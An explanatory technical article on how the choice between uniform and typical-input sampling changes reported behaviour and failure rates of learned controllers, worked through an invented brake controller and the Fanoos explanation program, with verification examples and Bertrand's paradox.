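# Uniform and typical-input sampling in the analysis of learned systems

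## What is sampled when a learned system's behaviour is described

Uniform sampling and typical-input sampling are two ways to choose the inputs on which to run a learned system when describing its behaviour. A learned system is a function fitted to data, such as a neural network, that maps an input to an output. Uniform sampling draws inputs from a region so that any two parts of equal volume are equally likely to be sampled. Typical-input sampling draws them from an estimate of how often each input occurs in use. The percentages reported for the same function can differ a hundredfold between the two methods. Engineers face this choice when they explain a controller or estimate its failure rate, and researchers who test language models face a version of it.

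### The function, the box and the inputs

An invented brake controller is enough to define the terms. Its inputs are the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output is a brake force. It brakes hard when speed exceeds 0.8 and distance is below 0.5, and otherwise brakes gently or not at all. The rule is stated here so that readers can check every figure by hand. With a real network, nobody would have the rule written down, which is why people sample.

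Here *f* denotes the function and *x* an input, so *f*(*x*) is the brake force commanded for one pair of speed and distance. The function does not include the vehicle's response to that command. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020), which presents a program for explaining learned systems, makes this distinction for a self-driving car, whose controller may signal a hard stop while ice on the road makes the vehicle do something else.

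Nobody can spread samples evenly over an unlimited range, so the analyst first sets limits. A box, or hypercube, is the set of inputs in which every variable lies between a stated lower and upper limit (the sides need not be equal). The bounding box is the largest box under consideration and sets the limits of the whole analysis. For the brake controller it is the unit square. For a network that balances a double pendulum on a moving cart, Bayani and Mitsch used a box with seven sides of very different lengths. The cart's position runs from −1 to 1, but the angle of the second segment runs only from −0.04 to 0.04. They based the limits on the 5% and 95% quantiles of simulated runs, then widened the box to include rarer inputs. Aviation has a rough counterpart in the "operational design domain", which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026)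 describes as the operating conditions under which a machine-learning component must work as expected.

A condition is a statement about inputs, outputs or both that is true or false of each case. "Speed is above 0.8" is a condition on inputs, and "the brake force is high" is one on outputs. Every condition picks out the part of the box made up of the inputs for which it is true.

The size of that part depends on how one measures it. Under the uniform distribution, the probability of a region is its volume divided by the volume of the bounding box. The typical-input distribution instead weights regions by how often inputs fall in them in use, as estimated by a user or from data. Software reliability researchers have long called this the operational profile, which the University of Washington's *Operational profiles* defines as the probability density over the entire input space that best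 represents how inputs will be selected during the software's lifetime. Both distributions can therefore cover the same box while weighting its parts differently.

Outputs have a distribution as well, but the analyst does not choose it directly. Draw an input from a distribution *D*, run *f* on it, write down the output and repeat. The outputs pile up in proportions that *f* and *D* jointly determine, and mathematicians call the result the pushforward of *D* under *f*. To find the probability that it gives to a set *A* of outputs, collect all the inputs that *f* sends into *A* and take their probability under *D*:

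(*f*₊*D*)(*A*) = *D*({*x* : *f*(*x*) is in *A*}).

Uniformly distributed inputs need not produce uniformly distributed outputs. Changing the input distribution *D* generally changes the pushforward, the resulting distribution of outputs, even if the network's weights stay the same.

### Somewhere, everywhere and usually

The claim "It brakes hard somewhere in the box" is true if at least one input in the box leads to hard braking, while "It brakes hard everywhere" requires that all of them do. Neither claim involves a probability. A property holds everywhere exactly when no input violates it, and formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove such claims about programs and networks, relies on this equivalence. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which software searches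 for an admissible input that violates the property. If the software can prove that no such input exists, the property holds for every admissible input. A test shows only whether the property holds for the one input vector tested.

Definitions for systems that act over time can combine "everywhere" and "somewhere" conditions. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) counts a network-controlled system as safe if, from every permitted starting state, it reaches its goal at some time step and avoids the unsafe states at every time step. This definition applies "everywhere" to starting states and both "somewhere" and "everywhere" to time steps, but it uses no distribution.

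These claims do depend on the region. In an image recognition example from *VeriFlow* (2024), a verifier searched for images that a network classified as a 0 or a 9 with low confidence. When it searched the whole input space, it returned meaningless noise. *VeriFlow* therefore fits a model of the data and restricts the search to inputs that the model rates as typical. So even the answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on a typical-input distribution, when that distribution defines the region to search.

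"Usually" is different because it compares amounts. Meel (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, observed that earlier work had mostly checked whether any violating input exists, and set out to estimate how many inputs to a binarized network satisfy a property. When the inputs form a finite list, counting them gives each the same weight, which is the discrete uniform distribution. For continuous inputs, *PREMAP* (2024) uses a ratio of volumes. The network has the property if the inputs that lead to the desired outputs fill at least a proportion *p* of the input region, with *p* = 0.9 in the paper's example. The brake controller just passes that test for the output "no hard braking", since the inputs that lead to hard braking fill a tenth of the square.

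Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, wrote the distribution into the definition. Let ψ be 1 for an input on which the property holds and 0 for any other. Then

*p*_D = the average of ψ(*x*) when *x* comes from *D*.

They drop the subscript where the context makes *D* clear, which does no harm in a proof. But an English sentence such as "it usually brakes" has no subscript to begin with, so a reader has to guess what *D* is. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask for the probability of a safe output given that the input follows a stated Gaussian distribution. Their question likewise has no answer without that condition.

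One learned system can be better than another in the worst case and still fail on a larger share of inputs. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this by drawing the decision boundaries of two image classifiers around one correctly classified input. The nearest misclassified point is further away for the first classifier than for the second, so the first is more robust by the worst-case measure. But the first misclassifies most of the points within the chosen radius, while the second misclassifies a smaller share of them.

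A property can also hold with probability 1 without holding everywhere. Suppose a rule requires a car to stay more than 10 cm from obstacles, and the controller can let the distance fall to exactly 10 cm. Bayani and Mitsch point out that the rule then formally fails, although the difference between "more than" and "at least" 10 cm may not matter in practice. A single exact distance is a line in the speed–distance square, and a line has no area, so uniform samples will miss it with probability 1. Typical samples will too, unless the controller tends to hold the car at exactly that distance.

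Whether something "usually" happens depends on what is counted. David Lewis argued in *Adverbs of quantification* (1975; online edition 2011) that it is too simple to read "always", "sometimes" and "usually" as "at all times", "at some times" and "at most times". For example, "the fog usually lifts before noon" can be true of most days, but it makes little sense as a claim about most moments. The same issue arises for a controller. Suppose it reads its sensors ten times a second, or 36,000 times in an hour's drive, and brakes hard on 36 of those readings. Hard braking then occurs on one reading in a thousand. But if those 36 readings belong to a single stop of 3.6 seconds, and every drive includes such a stop, hard braking occurs on every drive. The typical-input distribution in the brake example is a distribution over single readings.

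### The brake controller in numbers

The two thresholds, 0.8 for speed and 0.5 for distance, divide the unit square into four cells, and each cell's volume is its area. The typical weights are invented, but they reflect that most driving is slow, that fast driving mostly happens with a clear road ahead, and that fast cars are rarely close to an obstacle.

| Cell | Volume (uniform) | Typical weight | Brakes hard? |
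|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and near | 0.4 | 0.60 | no |
| Slow and far | 0.4 | 0.25 | no |
| Fast and near | 0.1 | 0.001 | yes |
| Fast and far | 0.1 | 0.149 | no |

Hard braking happens in only one cell, so its overall frequency is that cell's entry, which is 10% under the uniform distribution and 0.1% under the typical one. If we record only whether the braking was hard, the pushforward of the uniform distribution is 10% hard and 90% not hard, and that of the typical distribution is 0.1% hard and 99.9% not hard.

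Perhaps the overall figure is the wrong one to look at, since few people would ask how often a car brakes hard without asking when. "It usually brakes hard if it is going fast" looks more careful. Kratzer (2021), in *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics*, credits Lewis's essay with inspiring the view that an if-clause does not join two sentences together but restricts what a word like "usually" ranges over. In probability the restriction is a division. One takes the weight of the fast-and-near cell and divides it by the weight of both fast cells:

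- uniform: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 50%
- typical: 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.149) = about 0.7%

The if-clause removes the slow cells but only reduces the disagreement from a factor of 100 to a factor of 75. A restriction determines which inputs are kept, but not how they are weighted, and the two distributions weight the high-speed inputs differently. Uniform sampling splits them evenly between near and far, while typical driving puts nearly all of them far from any obstacle.

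Some questions have similar answers under both distributions. For example, when the controller is not braking hard, the car is slow in 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%, of cases under the uniform distribution and 0.85 / 0.999, or 85%, under the typical one, so "usually slow" is a fair description under either. The method does not guarantee such agreement, and someone who has computed only one of the two figures cannot tell whether the other is similar.

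So far the percentages have been exact, because the rule is known. An analyst with a real network has a finite number of runs. If a behaviour has probability *p* under the distribution in use, and the draws are independent, the chance that *n* draws never show it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For hard braking:

- 1,000 typical samples: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 37%
- 100 uniform samples: 0.9¹⁰⁰ = about 0.003%

More than one in three analysts who took a thousand typical samples would see no hard braking. They might then write that the controller never brakes hard, which is false, or that it hardly ever does under typical inputs, which is true. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires 29 uniform samples or 2,995 typical ones. An analyst who takes a hundred uniform samples will almost certainly see hard braking, about ten times on average, but would be wrong to expect it for one in ten inputs on the road.

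Something similar happened with a real learned controller, though the gap was between sampling and proof. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a retrained network drove a simulated car from 1,000 initial conditions in an environment where other cars braked, and there were no crashes. The researchers thought this promising enough to attempt verification against the full specification, for two to five cars. After 1.9 hours, the verifier returned 11,059 regions containing counterexamples. A counterexample to the specification need not be a crash, so they simulated from representative inputs for those regions and found 4,852 crashes with the other cars' default behaviour and 8,713 when the other cars braked. The earlier result was accurate for the 1,000 starts sampled, but it did not establish that the car was safe everywhere, and it supports the claim that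 the car is usually safe only for starts drawn in the same way.

An analyst can also combine uniform and typical-input sampling. Li and colleagues divide the input space into boxes that are provably safe or provably unsafe, drawing half their samples from the input distribution and half uniformly. They use the input distribution to find high-probability boxes, and the uniform samples to reach the margins of a region and to balance safe and unsafe cases better.

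When a user asks Fanoos a question containing "usually", the program samples uniformly from boxes where the condition might hold. Bayani and Mitsch thought this would show more of the range of behaviour and help with counterfactual reasoning. They noted that one could modify the program to use a distribution that the user supplies, such as an estimate of typical inputs, and they expected each method to be useful at some point in dealing with a learned system.

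## How Fanoos samples uniformly from boxes where a condition may hold

Fanoos is an interactive program in which the user types a question about a learned system and gets back a ranked list of short descriptions, such as "the second segment's angle is low". Bayani and Mitsch, both at Carnegie Mellon University, posted it in June 2020 and published it in 2022. They wanted explanations that could range from formal guarantees to rough tendencies. A user might need proof that a car always avoids collisions, but only need to know that it usually drives slowly when its battery is low. Adding the word "usually" to a question switches the program from proof to random sampling.

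### Three questions, each in two versions

The user starts with a library of predicates, each a named condition with an exact test. The predicate "move_at_high_speed" might be true whenever speed exceeds some threshold. Bayani and Mitsch suggest that such thresholds could be set from data, for instance by calling a value high if it reaches the 90% quantile. Typical inputs can therefore affect how an answer is worded even if every sample used to produce it is uniform.

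The user asks a question by choosing one of three openings and following it with predicates joined by "and" and "or". The opening determines which variables the user may mention and which ones the program describes in reply.

| Opening | The user's condition concerns | The reply describes |
|---|---|---|
| When do you … | outputs only | inputs |
| What do you do when … | inputs only | outputs |
| What are the circumstances in which … | inputs, outputs or both | inputs and outputs together |

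For the brake controller, "When do you brake hard?" would return descriptions of speeds and distances, and "What do you do when the car is fast?" would return brake forces. Each type of question also has a version with "usually".

### The search

Both versions look for the answer by cutting the bounding box into smaller boxes. Bayani and Mitsch adapted the method from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a verification technique that begins with a coarse picture of a system and adds detail only where the coarse picture leaves the question open. For a formal question, the search runs as follows:

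1. Cut the bounding box in half along every axis. With *d* inputs this gives 2ᵈ boxes, so 4 for the brake controller and 128 for the double pendulum, which has seven inputs.
2. For each box, compute limits that are guaranteed to contain the network's outputs. These limits form an output box.
3. Use a solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether the condition fails at every point of the input box and output box taken together. If so, discard the box.
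4. If the box is small enough, keep it.
5. Use the solver again to check whether the condition holds at every point. If so, cut the box down to the final size without further checks.
6. Otherwise cut the box along its longest scaled side, into two parts with probability 0.8 or three with probability 0.2, and treat each part in the same way.

"Scaled" means relative to the bounding box. If a side of the small box runs from *a*′ to *b*′ and the matching side of the bounding box runs from *a* to *b*, its scaled length is (*b*′ − *a*′) / (*b* − *a*). The program stops cutting when the longest scaled side is at most ε, a fraction the user picks at the start. Without scaling, the program would repeatedly cut the pendulum's cart position, which has a range of 2, before cutting the second segment's angle, which has a range of 0.08.

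The output limits come from simple arithmetic. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a function that never decreases. The largest possible sum uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight, and the smallest uses the opposite limits. For example, if a unit computes 3 × speed − 2 × distance − 1 on a box where speed runs from 0.5 to 1 and distance from 0 to 0.5, the largest sum is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and the smallest is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Since the function never decreases, applying it to those two numbers gives the unit's output limits, which serve as input limits for the next layer. The method works for feed-forward networks, but a network with loops would need something more elaborate.

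Limits computed this way always contain the true values, but they can be too wide because the calculation treats units as if they varied independently. For example, if two units both pass on the speed unchanged and a third subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0. But the first two units each have limits of 0 and 1, so the calculated limits for the difference are −1 and 1. If the program halves the speed range, these limits shrink to −0.5 and 0.5, and the solver can rule out "the output is above 0.6" on each half, which it could not do on the whole range. Cutting a box therefore tightens the limits as well as narrowing down where the condition may hold.

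A formal search may therefore keep boxes where the condition never holds, but it never discards a box where it does.

We can run the search by hand on the brake controller, which brakes hard when speed exceeds 0.8 and distance is below 0.5. We set ε to 0.25, assume exact output limits, and cut boxes only in half. Of the four starting boxes, only the one with speed from 0.5 to 1 and distance from 0 to 0.5 contains any hard braking. The program cuts this box at speed 0.75 and discards the lower-speed half, which contains no hard braking. It then cuts the remaining half at distance 0.25 into two boxes of the final size, both of which contain hard braking. These two boxes are the candidate region, the part of the square where the analysis has not ruled the condition out. They fill 12.5% of the square, while the controller brakes hard on 10% of it.

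Discarding boxes early keeps the search manageable. If the program discarded no boxes and only cut them in half, an ε of 0.125 would leave 8⁷ boxes for the pendulum, or about 2.1 million.

### What "usually" changes

For a "usually" question, random sampling replaces the solver's check that the condition fails throughout a box. The program tests the condition at randomly drawn points and discards the box if the condition is false at all of them. It also skips the check that the condition holds everywhere in a box, so it cuts and resamples each surviving box until the pieces reach the final size. Sampling lets a predicate be any test that a computer can run on a given case, whereas the solver needs a logical formula.

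Fanoos keeps a box if the condition holds for at least one sampled input. Bayani and Mitsch define the answer to a "usually" question as the subsets on which the condition "is true at least once via statistical sampling". This is much weaker than "usually" in ordinary English. Fanoos does not count how many samples satisfy the condition, so it can keep a box where the condition fails for 99 inputs in 100.

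The sampling reliably removes only cases with no volume, such as a car that comes to within exactly 10 cm of an obstacle, so "somewhere that random draws can find" would be a more accurate label than "usually". Other descriptions of the feature also overstate what it does. Bayani and Mitsch call it a "statistical tendency", and Bayani (2022), in *A Learning-Based Method for Automatic Operator Selection in the Fanoos XAI System*, writes of explaining the system's typical behaviour and its common cases.

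The published pseudocode checks the condition on points from the input box and the output box together. Taken literally, this could pair an input with an output that the network never gives for it. In the subtraction example, a draw could pair a speed of 0.3 with an output of 0.7, although the true output is always 0. Such false hits become less likely as the boxes shrink and the output limits tighten. The calculations below assume that the program runs the network on each sampled input, which avoids the problem.

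### The chance of missing a region

If the condition holds on a share *p* of a box's volume, each uniform draw has probability *p* of landing there. As with the brake controller, *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 draws, the program would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of discarding a box in which the condition holds for 1% of inputs. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 draws.

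The 100 draws are only an illustration. Bayani and Mitsch treat the number of samples per box as an adjustable parameter and give no value, so readers cannot calculate the miss rate of their experiments from the paper alone.

A miss matters most in a large box, because the search never returns to a box it has discarded and so loses every part of it, including parts where the condition holds throughout. The search also examines large boxes first, when a small region where the condition holds takes up the smallest share of its box.

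This becomes severe with many inputs. For the pendulum, which has seven, with ε = 0.125 and cuts in half, a starting box has sides half as long as those of the bounding box, and a final box has sides an eighth as long. A final box fills (1/4)⁷, or 1/16,384, of its starting box. If the condition held everywhere in one final box and nowhere else in the starting box, 100 draws from the starting box would have a 99.4% chance of missing it. All 100 draws from the final box would be hits, but the search would rarely reach it. With two inputs, the final box would fill 1/16 of the starting box, and the chance of a miss would be about 0.16%.

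A smaller ε does not help, because the loss happens before ε matters. Starting with 128 boxes helps somewhat. Bayani and Mitsch mention they could just as easily have started from the undivided bounding box, but for a "usually" question that would have made the region's initial share 128 times smaller.

The program samples again after every cut, so it can still miss a region that it found in a starting box. Suppose a region fills 1% of a starting box and always ends up whole on one side of the cut. Its share of the box doubles with each cut, to 2%, 4%, 8% and so on. With 100 fresh draws per box, the chance that at least one lands in the region is 63% in the starting box, then 87%, 98% and nearly 100%. The region's chance of appearing in the answer is the product of these, or 54%.

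If the search is repeated, two independent searches would have a 79% chance of finding such a region at least once. Fanoos can repeat a search with what Bayani calls the blank operator, which regenerates the boxes and the description without changing any setting. One of the operator's purposes is to measure how much answers vary at random. By default, however, Fanoos starts a follow-up answer from the boxes it already found, so a region it missed the first time can stay missing when the user asks for more detail.

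### From boxes to a ranked list

The search produces a set of boxes, possibly thousands, which the program has to turn into a few lines of text. For each box, it finds the predicates that fit, then samples outside the box at increasing distances and keeps the predicates that become false soonest. For example, "speed above 0.7" and "speed above 0.2" both fit the brake controller's box with speeds from 0.75 to 1, but only the first is false at a speed of 0.65, just outside the box, so the program keeps that one. If no named predicate fits well, the program usually prints the box's numerical ranges instead.

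Next it builds a list of predicates that covers all the boxes, without aiming for the smallest possible list. It repeatedly picks the predicate that constrains a still undescribed variable in the largest number of boxes, then makes a second pass to drop redundant predicates. It uses "and" to join predicates that apply to the same box into a single description.

Bayani and Mitsch illustrate this with a session on the double pendulum. The controller has two outputs, a torque and an estimate of the current state's value. The user asks when it usually gives a low torque and a high value estimate, and sets ε to 0.125. Fanoos returns six descriptions, each scored by the approximate share of volume that only it covers and the approximate share it covers in total. Fanoos sorts them by the first score, then by the second.

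| Description | Covered uniquely | Covered in total |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position near normal | 45.8% | 61.4% |
| Second segment's rate of rotation near normal | 31.0% | 52.0% |
| First segment's rate of rotation high | 12.0% | 37.9% |
| Second segment's angle low | 6.1% | 22.4% |
| Cart velocity low | 2.4% | 13.6% |
| First segment's angle low | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The six lines are alternatives, as if joined by "or". The 61.4% score means that "cart position near normal" applies to about 61.4% of the candidate region's volume. Bayani and Mitsch compare the scores to recall, the share of relevant cases that a description covers. The program has not calculated the chance of a low torque and a high value estimate when the cart is near its normal position. To calculate such chances, it would have to measure each predicate across the whole bounding box, which Bayani and Mitsch say takes considerable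 extra computation.

The two quantities can differ greatly. In the brake example, "the obstacle is near" applies to the whole candidate region for hard braking and would score 100%. But under uniform sampling, the controller brakes hard for only 20% of near inputs, because the speed is low in most of them.

The printed scores are also not quite consistent. If a unique share is the volume that only one description covers, the six unique shares can't overlap. They sum to 98.5%, so at most 1.5% of the volume is left for overlap. But the total for cart position exceeds its unique share by 15.6 percentage points, all of which would have to be overlap. Bayani and Mitsch call both scores approximate, and it is probably safest to use them only for the order of the list.

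When the user asks for a less abstract answer, the answer grows from six lines to 18. The first description now joins six predicates and covers 31% of the volume. The first two descriptions put the cart's position at "high", whereas the shorter answer began with "near normal". Both descriptions can be correct because they cover different parts of the candidate region, but someone who read only the shorter answer would have formed a different impression.

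The user's other question in the session is a formal one about when the torque is large while the first segment rotates slowly. Fanoos gives 32 descriptions and condenses them to three on request. It ranks these by volume too, so uniform weighting affects the order of the list even when the solver, rather than sampling, determines which boxes belong in the answer.

### The case for uniform draws, and impossible inputs

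The brake controller supports Bayani and Mitsch's expectation that uniform draws show more of the range of behaviour. A hundred uniform draws from the whole square almost always include hard braking, while a hundred typical draws miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If Fanoos began with typical draws from the undivided square, it would therefore discard the square at the outset about nine times out of ten and report that the controller never brakes hard. That would be a serious fault in a tool for finding out what a controller can do, though perhaps tolerable for somebody interested only in ordinary driving. This argument for uniform sampling concerns finding behaviour, and it gives no reason to treat a share of volume as a frequency.

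Uniform sampling may produce impossible inputs. One of the pendulum's seven inputs is a coordinate of the second segment, which is geometrically related to the others, but uniform sampling ignores this relation. Bayani and Mitsch's remedy is to add a predicate that excludes the impossible cases, so an input counts only if it satisfies both the original condition and the new one.

This requires the user to know which inputs are impossible and be able to write a test for them. To add a condition on inputs, the user must also ask about "the circumstances in which" something happens, because "when do you" questions may mention only outputs.

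The remedy also fails under uniform sampling if the predicate requires the coordinate to match the angles exactly, because the inputs that pass have no volume and the draws will never hit one. The user therefore has to allow some tolerance. But if the tolerated band fills only 1% of a box, then *p* is at most 0.01 even when the original condition holds everywhere in the band, and 100 draws again miss the condition at least 37% of the time. Tightening the predicate excludes more impossible inputs but also makes the search more likely to miss possible ones.

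Bayani and Mitsch left sampling from a user-supplied distribution as a possible modification, which would require changing more than one part of the program. Drawing the test points from that distribution would change which boxes survive, but the program would still rank the descriptions by volume. For the list to reflect typical use, the program would also have to weight each box by its probability under the distribution.

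### What the experiments measured

Bayani and Mitsch tested whether descriptions become more or less abstract when a user asks. They used the pendulum controller and a polynomial regression with five inputs and three outputs that models computer processor usage. They generated more than 130 interactions automatically, without human users. For each one, they picked the system and the type of question at random and built the question from up to four alternatives, each with up to four predicates. After the first answer, a script requested a less abstract version and then a more abstract one, or the reverse. This produced several hundred descriptions.

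The researchers compared each answer with the one before it, using measures of the boxes, measures of the text's structure, and a count of words they had themselves labelled as more or less abstract. The results went in the intended direction. For the processor model, a request for less abstraction added a median of 8,417.5 boxes and 7 alternatives to the description, while a request for more abstraction removed 8,678 boxes and 7.5 alternatives. The changes were smaller for the pendulum, where a request for less abstraction added 2 boxes and 2 alternatives, and a request for more removed 16 boxes and 2.5 alternatives.

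When the script requested less abstract descriptions of the pendulum controller, the total volume of the boxes fell by a median of 0.168, on a scale where the bounding box has volume 1. The controller had not changed, so the size of the candidate region depends partly on how finely the program divides the space into boxes. In a formal search, tighter output limits would produce such a fall. In a "usually" search, missed regions could also contribute, but the published results pool all the question types and don't separate these effects.

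The experiments therefore support the claim that Fanoos can adjust its level of detail. They did not test the stated reasons for uniform sampling, because they neither compared it with typical-input sampling nor checked how often a "usually" answer left out a region where the condition held.

The extension of June 2022 does not add a choice of input distribution either. Bayani describes 101 operators, which are actions the program can take when a user wants a more or less abstract answer, and a method for learning which one to apply. The operators can change ε, the merging of boxes, the choice of axes to cut, the distances for sampling outside a box and the set of allowed predicates, among other settings. To train the method before real people use it, Bayani wrote a simulated user that judges whether each new description has moved in the requested direction. One of its five criteria is the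 volume that named predicates cover, so the program would learn from uniform weights here too. Bayani described the experiments with this extension as still under way.

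## What uniform sampling over a box assumes

Uniform sampling gives equal weight to parts of the box with equal volume, so it is neutral only relative to the limits the analyst sets and the way the analyst represents the inputs. Changing either one can change the reported percentages, even though the learned system stays the same.

### Limits

The brake controller brakes hard when speed exceeds 0.8 and distance is below 0.5, which covers 10% of the unit square. Suppose a new sensor has twice the range, so the analyst lets distance run from 0 to 2. The hard-braking region still has an area of 0.1, but the box now has an area of 2, so the region's share drops to 5%. Among fast inputs, the share that triggers hard braking drops from 50% to 25%.

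A statement that specifies the range of inputs it covers avoids the problem. For example, "The controller brakes hard for half of the fast inputs with a distance below 1" is true in both boxes.

Small changes to the input ranges compound when there are many inputs. Widening every side of a seven-dimensional box by 10% nearly doubles its volume (1.1⁷ = 1.95), so a behaviour that occurs only inside the old box loses almost half its share of the volume.

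Bayani and Mitsch used data to set the limits of the box for Fanoos. For the model of processor usage, they rescaled each of the five inputs so that its smallest and largest training values became 0 and 1, then used its 5% and 95% quantiles as the limits.

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit | Part of the 0–1 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory reads | 0.0000 | 0.0369 | 3.7% |
| System calls | 0.0095 | 0.4245 | 41.5% |
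| System read calls | 0.0028 | 0.0992 | 9.6% |
| Free memory | 0.0061 | 0.6275 | 62.1% |
| Free swap space | 0.4324 | 0.8318 | 39.9% |

The product of the last column is 0.037%, so the box takes up less than a two-thousandth of the volume between the smallest and largest values. Yet it contains at least half of the data, because each of the five pairs of quantiles excludes at most 10%. A condition that held throughout this box and nowhere else would have a share of 100% if the limits were the quantiles, and 0.037% if they were the smallest and largest values. The uniform distribution over this box therefore already depends on typical inputs, because the data determine which inputs are in the box and only those inputs are weighted evenly.

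Bayani and Mitsch widened the pendulum's box partly to include states that may never have appeared in the network's training. The simulator ends a run when the tip of the second segment falls below a certain height, so simulated runs don't show what the controller would do next. Wider limits let a user check whether it would attempt a sensible recovery, but they also give rare states more weight in every share of volume that Fanoos reports.

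### Coordinates

An analyst could also keep the limits at 0 and 1 but record the square of the distance. "Distance below 0.5" then becomes "squared distance below 0.25", and uniform sampling gives hard braking a share of 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. The analyst could instead square the speed, which is easy to defend because a car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. "Speed above 0.8" then becomes "squared speed above 0.64", and the share is 0.36 × 0.5 = 18%. In both cases, the controller responds to each physical situation as before.

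The percentages differ because equal steps in the square are unequal steps in the original variable. In general, if *g* is a smooth increasing function on the interval from *a* to *b*, sampling *g*(*x*) uniformly means sampling *x* with density

*g*′(*x*) / (*g*(*b*) − *g*(*a*)).

For the square on the interval from 0 to 1, this density is 2*x*, which puts more samples at large distances. The density is constant only when *g* is a straight line, so converting metres to feet or rescaling the processor data to 0–1 makes no difference. *g* can also be the cumulative distribution of typical speeds, which gives the fraction of typical speeds at or below *x*. Sampling uniformly in that coordinate is the same as drawing typical speeds. Any distribution with a positive density on an interval is uniform in some coordinate, so "uniform" identifies a distribution only when the coordinate is specified.

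Fanoos's pendulum model contains such a change of coordinates. Fanoos samples angles, and the model converts them to sines and cosines before they reach the network. The first segment's angle runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Sampling it uniformly puts 10% of draws within 0.02 of zero, while sampling its cosine uniformly would put only 1% there. Because the controller's job is to keep the pole upright, an analyst who sampled the cosine would see ordinary operation much less often.

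Mathematicians have known about this difficulty since at least 1889, when Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer depends on how one draws the chord:

- Choosing both endpoints uniformly on the circle gives 1/3.
- Choosing a point uniformly along a radius, and drawing the chord at right angles to the radius there, gives 1/2.
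- Choosing the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle gives 1/4.

The last two answers differ for the same reason the braking figures do. A chord is long enough when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. The second procedure samples the midpoint's distance from the centre uniformly, while the third in effect samples the square of that distance uniformly.

Bertrand's paradox is a standard objection to the principle of indifference, which recommends giving possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. The principle gives a number only after someone chooses how to divide up the possibilities. The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied in 1973 that the chord problem has a unique answer, 1/2, if the answer must not depend on the circle's size or position. His argument may settle the chord problem, but an analyst deciding whether to sample a car's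 speed or its square has no comparable symmetry to use.

An analyst who presents 10% as the chance of hard braking, arguing that nobody knows the real distribution, is therefore making an unsupported assumption about driving. In a search for behaviour, the choice of coordinate only affects how likely the search is to miss something.

### Many inputs and impossible combinations

In a box with *d* dimensions, the region where every input lies in the central 90% of its range holds 0.9ᵈ of the volume. That is 81% for two inputs, 48% for the pendulum's seven and about 0.003% for 100. More than half of uniform draws for the pendulum therefore have at least one input in the outer 10% of its range. With 100 inputs, nearly every draw does, and a draw has ten such inputs on average.

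Typical inputs can be distributed very differently from uniform samples. Suppose an input has 100 independent coordinates, each normally distributed, and the box extends three standard deviations either side of the mean. The central 90% of each axis then contains 99.3% of that coordinate's typical values, so about half of all typical inputs (0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%) lie within the central 90% of every axis. Uniform sampling hits that region about three times in 100,000 draws.

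A box also contains combinations that cannot occur, because its limits restrict each input separately. One dataset in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) lists the 958 boards on which a game of tic-tac-toe can end when crosses move first. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and fewer than 5% of them are finished games. Most of the others, such as a board with nine crosses, cannot arise in a game, but a classifier trained on finished games will still return a prediction for them.

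A better choice of coordinates can remove some impossible combinations. The pendulum network takes as input the position of the second segment's end in fixed coordinates, but sensible values depend heavily on where the cart is. Bayani and Mitsch therefore sampled the end's position relative to the cart, from −0.5 to 0.5, and added the cart's position before running the network. The cart moves between −1 and 1, so a box in fixed coordinates would have needed to include end positions from −1.5 to 1.5 to cover the same cases. In two-thirds of that box's volume, the end would have been more than 0.5 from the cart.

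Fanoos still draws the relative position independently of the two angles, so this change removes only some of the impossible combinations.

### Why analysts still choose it

Uniform sampling needs no dataset, so anyone with the network and a list of permitted input ranges can run the analysis or repeat it. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) note that formal methods of explanation ignore input distributions because these are "not readily available", and assume instead that inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, which reduces probability to counting.

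They illustrate this with a small decision tree with three inputs. For one case, they hold the third input at its actual value and let the other two vary. Each of these has four possible values, so there are 16 combinations, and the tree gives the original answer for 15 of them. Fixing the third input alone therefore preserves the answer with probability 15/16, or 93.75%, above the 93% they require. Algorithms can do this counting efficiently, without listing every combination, for decision trees and several other kinds of classifier.

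Counting depends on how the values are divided up, just as volume depends on coordinates. With the third input held fixed, at least two of the first input's values have the same effect on the tree's output. If the dataset had recorded those two as a single value, 11 of the 12 combinations would match, or 91.7%, and the third input alone would no longer meet the 93% requirement.

Dandl and colleagues give another reason. They want explanations that are faithful to the model rather than to the process that generated the data. In their example, a bank's model rates a 22-year-old customer as a moderate risk for a loan of €4,000, and they look for a box around her in which the rating stays the same. In the box they find, her age can vary from 19 to 22, the loan from €4,000 to €5,389 and its duration from 26 to 33 months, all at once. The training data may contain too few people like her to show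 much about where the rating changes. Uniform samples can fill the gaps, and the result won't change just because the bank starts to attract different customers.

### Spreading points more evenly

Uniform random draws cover a box evenly only on average. Sixteen draws over sixteen equal cells leave about 36% of the cells empty, since each cell has a (15/16)¹⁶ chance of receiving no draws. Statisticians have developed sampling designs that leave fewer gaps.

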